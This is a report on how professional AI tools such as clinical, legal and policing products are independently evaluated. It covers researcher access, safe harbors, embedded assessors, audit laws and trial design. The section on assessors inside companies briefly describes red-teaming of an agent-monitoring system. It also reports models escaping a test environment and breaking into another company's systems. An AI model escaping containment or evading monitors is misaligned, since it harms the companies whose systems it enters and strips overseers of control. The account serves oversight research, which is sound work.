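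Researchers need version numbers to compare studies of a tool that keeps changing. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found only 11 studies of the tool and warned that its continuous updates make one-time tests hard to compare. If two studies disagree and the versions they tested are unknown, nobody can tell whether the methods differed or the product changed. LexisNexis reserves the right to change its services without notice.

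Vendors often hold the most complete logs of how people use their tools. The French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) describes an October study in *JAMA* of 271 million questions that more than 950,000 US clinicians asked OpenEvidence. About 33% concerned treatment and 14% diagnosis, although most published evaluations test diagnosis or exam questions. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

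Outside evaluators could use those shares to design a more realistic test. The study did not measure whether the answers were right, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence. Its publisher, the JAMA Network, also licenses content to the company.

Researchers can answer a few questions only if they have the model itself. Kamran and colleagues inferred from the timing of scores that the scores from Epic's first sepsis model reflected doctors' existing suspicions of sepsis. With a copy of the model, they could have tested this by deleting the blood-culture order from a patient's record and recalculating the score. Copies of the LLMs would not settle the dispute about whether the medical exam questions were in their training text, because researchers would have to search the text itself.

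### The safe harbor proposal

Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor, a promise by AI companies not to punish good-faith research. The legal part would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed accepted rules for reporting flaws, and the technical part would protect their accounts from suspension. An open letter that year, signed by over 350 people, asked for legal protection and for independent reviewers to help decide who gets access, so that companies could not simply choose their own evaluators.

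Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) favour safe harbors for outside evaluators in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested. They argue that thousands of people are willing to test AI systems, far more than any company could employ, and that outsiders notice problems a company's own staff would miss. Brundage and colleagues want to protect only people who follow established good practice, and to avoid a liability gap in which nobody is held responsible when a careless tester harms someone.

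Developers have offered researchers free API credits for safety work. These lower costs, but Adan and colleagues count them as only partly under the evaluator's authority because the provider can withdraw them. In 2026, developers made a bigger offer, to let assessors work inside the companies.

These offers come from developers of general models, and a promise from OpenAI would not stop OpenEvidence or LexisNexis from closing a researcher's account. Thomson Reuters also makes its customers follow the rules of the outside companies whose models it uses, so a researcher testing a legal tool might need protection from two companies.

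Companies have reasonable objections to giving outside researchers access. An attacker could pose as a researcher, which is one reason the proposals protect researchers only if they follow rules on reporting flaws. Privacy is a harder problem for professional tools than for chatbots, because the recordings behind a medical note or a police report contain information that patients and witnesses never agreed to share with a university. A hospital can have its own researchers analyse records it already holds, as Michigan did, but a vendor with data from hundreds of customers has no such simple solution.

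Vendors also fear that testers will copy their products, and OpenEvidence made a similar complaint about the NYU team. But OpenEvidence's API terms already forbid customers from using its answers to develop competing AI models. Applying that rule to researchers would address much of the concern without denying them access.

### Degrees of independence

Bommasani and colleagues distinguish evaluations by the developer, by contractors it hires, and by third parties with no commercial tie to it. Many of the studies in the eight cases fall between these categories, so it is more informative to ask separately who paid, who controlled the data and who did the analysis.

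| Study | Who paid | Who controlled the data | Who did the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, company study | OpenAI | Penda | Almost entirely OpenAI and Penda staff |
| OpenEvidence, Feng and colleagues | OpenEvidence paid the graders | OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey | Outside researchers |
| AI Consult, later trial | Gates Foundation | Penda staff helped extract the data | Outside researchers |
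| Draft One, Manchester | No outside funder | The police department | A team that included a police lieutenant |
| AI scribes, UCLA | UCLA and the National Institutes of Health | UCLA | UCLA researchers |

The first study is the least independent of its vendor. The last two are the most independent of theirs, but they were not independent of the customer. A customer usually has less reason than a vendor to want a good result, especially before buying the product, but afterwards it may not want to learn that it wasted its money.

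Control of the data probably matters more than who analyses it. Jean Feng could run a blinded analysis of the OpenEvidence survey, but no analysis could undo the company's choice of which physicians to invite. Publishing all the questions, answers and ratings partly makes up for this, because sceptics can look for signs of a skewed sample.

A Cochrane review found more positive outcomes in industry-funded medical studies than in other studies, but no difference in the standard measures of bias. Readers therefore can't rely on a methods checklist to detect a sponsor's influence. There is still too little evidence to show whether industry funding inflates results for AI tools.

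Papers seldom make clear who could have stopped their publication. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know whether a developer paid the evaluator or limited what the evaluator could disclose. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They would let companies correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions.

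### Who can run the test again

Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, which means deciding what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. They examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that evaluators who had design authority without infrastructure authority were at most partially independent.

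In an international exercise in 2025, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tests on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. They are credited as co-authors, but the published record doesn't show that they ran any of the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing. Adan and colleagues conclude only that credit for contributing to a test doesn't prove that an institute can conduct one, not that Kenya was unable to repeat the work.

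The sample is small, at twelve projects, and the researchers relied on documents, so they may have missed informal arrangements. But the distinction between design and infrastructure authority fits the commercial cases well. A university team with a subscription has full design authority over its questions but almost no infrastructure authority, because the vendor can change the product or close the account before anyone repeats the test. A hospital that holds its own records is in a stronger position. Michigan's researchers, for example, could return to Epic's model years later with a new method for separating prediction from treatment.

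### Assessors inside companies

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators should have roughly the same access as an employee, including to internal systems, staff and documents. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

METR ran the first such assessment of a leading AI developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material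 to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Working inside a company therefore doesn't guarantee that evaluators will see what matters. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, but the value of this depends on the terms. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, a detailed public report at least every quarter, and only a narrow right for the company to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any removal affected the conclusions. Anthropic's redactions to METR's later study of AI-assisted research show why these terms matter.

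Evaluators who work on site may see trade secrets by accident, and hosting them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. They also argue that working on site can be more secure than sending sensitive material out.

The proposal concerns how AI developers use their own models, but the method would also suit some professional tools. For example, an outside evaluator working at Axon could check the company's automatic comparisons of drafts with final reports and publish the results without taking any police reports out of the company.

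### Which audit laws reach professional tools

Illinois has the clearest legal requirement for outside audits of AI companies. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers, which build the most capable general models, to publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party to audit their compliance each year, according to Charnock and colleagues. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the audits begin in 2028. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires its signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test their models.

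Neither would show a buyer whether a professional tool works. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o ran AI Consult, may well need an Illinois audit, but the auditor would assess catastrophic risks, not whether clinics in Nairobi prescribed the right antibiotic. Building a scribe or a legal assistant on someone else's model doesn't make a company a frontier developer.

Other laws do cover particular tools. Software like Transpara falls under the European rules for medical devices, though buyers can't read the certification files. New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The audit doesn't measure whether a tool picks good employees.

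Buyers can set stricter terms than the law requires. Brundage and colleagues want governments to make audits a condition of buying frontier AI, with especially strong requirements in health and defence. A hospital or police department could adapt the idea by insisting on the right to test a tool, keep its version history and publish results that name the product. A large health system might get those terms, but a single police department would have less bargaining power unless it negotiated jointly with others.

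## Design problems that recur in randomized studies

A hospital that gets permission to test a tool and publish the results still has to design a trial that answers its question. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but it doesn't prevent the vendor from updating the tool during the trial or the control group from using ChatGPT.

Two papers from 2026 cover recurring design problems in detail. In the first, Paskov and colleagues asked 16 researchers what had gone wrong in their own studies of people working with AI. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, so the interviews may miss problems specific to vendors' trials. In the second, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues adapted established practices from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering into 33 guidelines. They acknowledge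 that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

### Four kinds of validity, and transparency

Kelly and colleagues group the threats to validity by the conclusion they undermine. Construct validity means that a study measures what it claims to. A trial that scores "code quality" only with an automatic style checker lacks construct validity, because neat code can still be wrong or hard to maintain.

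Internal validity is about whether access to AI caused the difference between the groups. If the people in the control group who find the tasks hardest drop out, the remaining controls will be the stronger ones, and AI will look less useful than it is. Kelly and colleagues mistakenly say that this would inflate the apparent effect of AI.

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. If a tool helps beginners a lot but doesn't help experts, a trial made up mostly of beginners will overstate the tool's benefit to an office of experts.

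Statistical conclusion validity is about whether the data are strong enough to support the claim. If the true effect is 0.4 standard deviations, which is moderate, a trial with 30 people per group has only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference. The observed effect would have to be at least 0.52 standard deviations to be significant, so any trial of this size that did find the effect would overstate it.

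Kelly and colleagues add transparency to these four. Transparency means that outsiders can see and check what the researchers did. A paper is not transparent if it says only that participants used "an AI writing assistant", without giving the model or its instructions. Researchers should also share their data, because analysts often disagree. In research on the social and behavioural sciences that Kelly and colleagues cite, 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% came close to its estimate.

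### Tools that change during a study

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who was working on a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had begun refusing many more requests although its name had not changed. The team could no longer access the earlier version.

The effect of an update depends on who receives it. If everyone in the AI group gets it on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result is a blend of two products. Suppose a scribe saves 10% of note-writing time for eight weeks, and an update raises the saving to 20% for the last four:

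(8 × 10% + 4 × 20%) ÷ 12 = 13.3%

If a vendor updates a tool at every clinic partway through a trial and the update increases the tool's effect, the average effect over the whole trial is too high for the old version and too low for the new one. An update that made the tool more cautious could have the reverse result. If the vendor instead updates one clinic at a time, people in the same trial group use different versions, and it is hard to separate the effect of the update from differences between clinics.

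An update to the tool may show up as a sudden change in results, refusals or answer length. Researchers can check for such changes by running the same few prompts every week.

Researchers can avoid updates in the middle of a trial by freezing the tool's version. Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study and give researchers secure access to stored copies. This requires the vendor's cooperation, and the tested version may no longer be on sale when the trial ends. Researchers can also let the tool change and compare results before and after each update, but that takes many more participants. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing for the effect itself, and comparing two versions requires a similar increase.

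### Control groups that use AI anyway

The control group in an AI trial may have a tool similar to the one being tested on their phones, whereas the control group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug.

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) estimated how many people in the control group used AI even though the study had not given it to them. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer a boss's email about a business problem, and randomly gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The software recorded when anyone left the page and saved each draft answer every minute. In the control group, 31% left the page. The researchers looked for signs of AI use among them, such as pasted chatbot text or a sudden jump in the word count, and concluded that 13% of the control group had probably used AI. This method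 would miss anyone who read an answer off a phone and typed it in without leaving the page.

In the group with the assistant, 84% used it. The trial therefore compared a group in which 84% used AI with one in which about 13% did, a difference of 71 percentage points. If AI adds 10 points to the score of anyone who uses it, such a trial will find:

10 × 0.71 = 7.1 points

The bias is towards zero, so a helpful tool looks less helpful and a harmful one less harmful. Smaller effects also take more people to detect. The required number grows with the square of the dilution:

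1 ÷ 0.71² = 1.98

So the combination of controls who use AI and participants who ignore it nearly doubles the size of the trial.

Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested removing control participants who break the rules by using AI. This is risky because people may turn to AI when they are struggling, so removing them could leave an unusually strong control group. Kelly and colleagues recommend comparing all participants by the group they were randomly assigned to, then estimating the effect on actual users as a check. The second estimate requires researchers to know who used AI. One interviewee's solution was an amnesty after the study, in which participants could admit to using AI without penalty.

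Researchers can lend out locked-down laptops or block websites to keep the control group from using AI, but this costs money and makes the work less realistic. Paying participants for good results makes their effort more realistic, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

Even without cheating, the AI can affect the control group. A colleague in the AI group may share a useful template with the control group, which again shrinks the measured effect. Controls who resent missing out may stop trying, which makes the AI look better, or work harder to prove a point, which makes it look worse. Logs of active time and revisions can help detect these changes in effort.

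### Participants who are still learning the tool

An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might gain little from AI, but could succeed at the same task after six months of practice. A short trial can therefore underestimate how much a tool will help experienced users. It can also overestimate the benefit if people work harder with a new tool for a few weeks and then lose interest.

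Researchers can look for either effect by plotting the results by week or by the number of tasks each person has done. A rising benefit suggests learning, and a falling one suggests a novelty effect. A vendor's update can also make the benefit rise, so the plot is hard to interpret unless the tool's version stays the same during the study.

Training helps participants learn to use an AI tool faster. Cruces and colleagues gave the AI group a short tutorial with an unrelated exercise, and 77% finished it. If only the AI group gets training, some of its advantage may come from the training itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, therefore suggests training both groups. It also reports that participants often use AI less than researchers expect, though some rely on it so heavily that they forget they can search the internet.

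Training participants takes paid hours, and the results apply to people who may be better prepared than a typical customer's staff. A cheaper option is to measure experience beforehand and balance the groups on it, but that doesn't help with a new tool that nobody has used for long. A longer trial would give people time to learn, but it would also give the vendor more time to change the tool and the control group more chances to use AI.

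### Tasks too short or tidy to resemble the job

Cruces and colleagues designed their experiment to take 20 minutes. Participants answered an email that came with a report containing all the information they needed, and the researchers had loaded the same report into the AI assistant. AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and 0.83 among the others.

This was a sensible design for comparing people with different levels of education on the same task. But at the housing-advice office, a caseworker also has to find the tenancy agreement, phone the tenant and decide whether to send a letter at all. A tool that halves the writing time may barely affect the rest of this work. Tidy tasks therefore probably exaggerate the benefit in most cases. They can also hide it, for example if the task is so easy that people get nearly full marks without help.

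Scores bunched at the top are a sign that a task is too easy, but it is otherwise hard to tell from a trial's own data whether its tasks were realistic. Researchers can ask participants. When Cruces and colleagues did, 25% of the less educated control group said the task was not at all like their job or anything else they had faced.

Using real work is a remedy, but it is expensive. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Real tasks also vary more, as the Manchester police reports did, so a trial needs more of them to get a precise estimate.

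AI can also change the work itself. In METR's second coding trial, some developers said they attempted different kinds of tasks when they had AI agents. Others said they produced code of different quality or wrote a different amount of documentation. Comparing minutes per task can't capture these changes.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a bad outcome affects 2.0% of patients, and researchers want to know whether a tool reduces it to 1.5%. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

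n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number per group, p₁ is the rate without the tool (0.020) and p₂ is the rate with it (0.015). The value of z₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the tool has no effect. The value of z₂ is 0.84, which gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With these numbers:

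n = 2.80² × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.005² = about 10,800

This assumes that every patient is a separate piece of evidence. If chance assigns the tool to clinicians, each clinician's patients share that clinician's habits and skill, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. The design effect is the factor by which the trial has to grow to make up for this:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

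The number of patients per clinician is m. ICC is the intracluster correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. It is 0 if patients of the same clinician are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they all have the same outcome. If each clinician sees 90 patients and the ICC is 0.01:

1 + (90 − 1) × 0.01 = 1.89

10,800 × 1.89 = about 20,400 per group

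The trial would need about 227 clinicians in each group. Even an ICC of 0.01 means, for an outcome this rare, that clinicians' underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. Following more patients per clinician doesn't help much. With 180 patients per clinician, each group would still need about 167 clinicians, and the number of patients per group would rise to about 30,100.

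The size of the fall matters even more:

| Fall to detect | Patients per group, no clustering | With a design effect of 1.89 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,400 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,100 | 138,000 |

The Kenyan trial, with about 4,700 patients per group, was big enough for the first row but not the others.

Kelly and colleagues want a stricter threshold for new claims about AI, a p-value below .005 instead of .05. This would raise the required sample size from 20,400 to about 34,600, although they allow a looser threshold for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. Most trials are far smaller. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, can reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation in a score, but it is far too small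 to study rare harms.

### Results that arrive late

A trial's results can be old by the time they are published, because researchers need time to negotiate access, follow participants, grade the work and get through peer review. The Kenyan trial's paper appeared almost a year after the last patient enrolled, and MASAI's primary outcome appeared almost five years after the first woman took part.

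*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the time from the release of the newest model named in a study to the study's publication. Across 5,775 medical papers, the average had reached about 18 months by the second quarter of 2026. It would have been about 33 months if researchers had kept studying the same mix of models as in 2023, so they are switching to newer models, but not fast enough to keep up. Part of the 18 months passes before data collection begins. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found a shorter typical delay of about nine months, but in only 40 hand-picked records.

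Some studies use weak models from the start. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined 18,574 evaluations of LLMs and found that the median paper tested models that were behind the best available at the time. The gap was about a third as large among papers that stated when they ran their tests, so unreported test dates may exaggerate it. The audit also estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Readers can easily take such conclusions to describe current products.

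### Ways to keep results current

A versioned test set is the cheapest way to keep up with product updates. The housing-advice office could keep its hundred letter requests, run them again after every update, and label each set of answers with the date and product version. It would learn within days whether the drafts had got worse, but not whether caseworkers had started checking them less. Public test questions can end up in a model's training text, as with the medical exam questions, so the office should keep some of its requests private.

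Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed that organisations share the cost of developing realistic tasks for studies with people. Standard libraries of these tasks would make trials cheaper to design and easier to compare. Each new trial would still have to recruit participants, and researchers might settle on tasks that are easy to score instead of those that matter.

Repeating a small trial every few months is the only one of these approaches that regularly measures the effect on people's work with a control group. But small trials give imprecise estimates, which makes it hard to tell whether the effect has changed from one trial to the next. Participants also change between trials. One interviewee pointed out that the same people would be more familiar with LLMs six months later, and in METR's repeat trial, some developers refused to work without AI. METR has considered shorter, more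 intensive experiments with higher pay to improve compliance.

Continuous monitoring uses records that an organisation already collects. It is quick and covers everyone, but without a control group it can't separate the tool's effect from other changes. Paskov and colleagues suggest using phased rollouts, as the UW Health scribe trial did. This costs little extra when the organisation is already introducing the tool in stages.

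Surveys are also quick. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and METR's first trial showed that such impressions can be unreliable.

The best combination for a buyer is probably to run a private test set on every update and a randomized rollout for each major new product. The test set can show that an update has changed the tool's answers, which is a reason to study the work again.

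### Whether old trials still teach anything

Trials of older AI tools can still be useful because people change more slowly than software. Patients who leave symptoms out of a question to GPT-4o may also leave them out when they ask a newer model. Clinicians who ignore valid alerts may continue to do so when the alerts improve. Old trials also provide the baseline needed to measure how much a tool has improved.

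Trial results can become outdated because new tools can change the job as well as the quality of the help. A programmer who hands whole tasks to an agent is not working like the participants in METR's first trial. Users' habits also change, and a newer medical chatbot might ask about symptoms that a user left out. A buyer who relies on an old average could reject a tool that now works, or trust safeguards that the vendor has since removed.

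*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* points out that a 500-day-old study can still be the best evidence about a past product, while a 20-day-old benchmark can mislead if it doesn't identify the system tested. It recommends separating what a study measured at the time from what it implies about the present. A percentage from an old study is usually a poor forecast for a new version, but a finding about how people use advice remains useful until there is evidence that their behavior has changed.

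### What a report must disclose

Medical researchers have standard checklists for trial plans and reports. The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* covers the plan, and the *CONSORT 2025 statement* covers the final report, with 30 items and a new section on open science. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, known as CONSORT-AI, added 14 items for AI trials in 2020. These include the version of the algorithm, the handling of poor-quality input, the skills users need and any analysis of errors.

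*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked 65 trials and found that only about 20% properly reported which version of the AI they tested. Only three of the 52 journals that published the trials required or recommended the reporting checklist for AI trials.

*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in 74 newer reports, nearly all on LLMs. Only 23% fully reported the model version, although this was a strict test that also covered, for example, whether the version had changed during the trial. The system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the LLM how to behave, appeared in 27%. None fully explained how the researchers had handled poor-quality input.

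Careless reporting only partly explains this. CONSORT-AI was written with conventional AI in mind, such as software that reads scans. Researchers can check a scan's resolution in advance, but a question that a patient types during the trial has no obvious minimum quality.

A version name may not be enough to identify an LLM. "GPT-4" covers several models, and a website and an API may give different answers. Settings also affect answers. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which GPT-4o's diagnostic accuracy on four emergency cases fell from 100% to 89.4% when researchers raised its temperature, a setting that makes answers more random. They want reports to give the base model, any other components, the version, the dates of use, the method of access, the system prompt and the settings.

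Current checklists for generative AI cover each of these details, but they are not specific to randomized trials. *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists the available guidelines and others still in development.

Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to report how many people dropped out of each group, how much each group actually used AI, what the control group had instead, and any support from AI companies, including free access. For trials with clusters, they also want the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which later researchers need to calculate their sample sizes.

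When a vendor keeps a commercial tool's system prompt secret, researchers can still publish the test dates, the method of access and the tool's answers. They can also state which details the vendor refused to provide.
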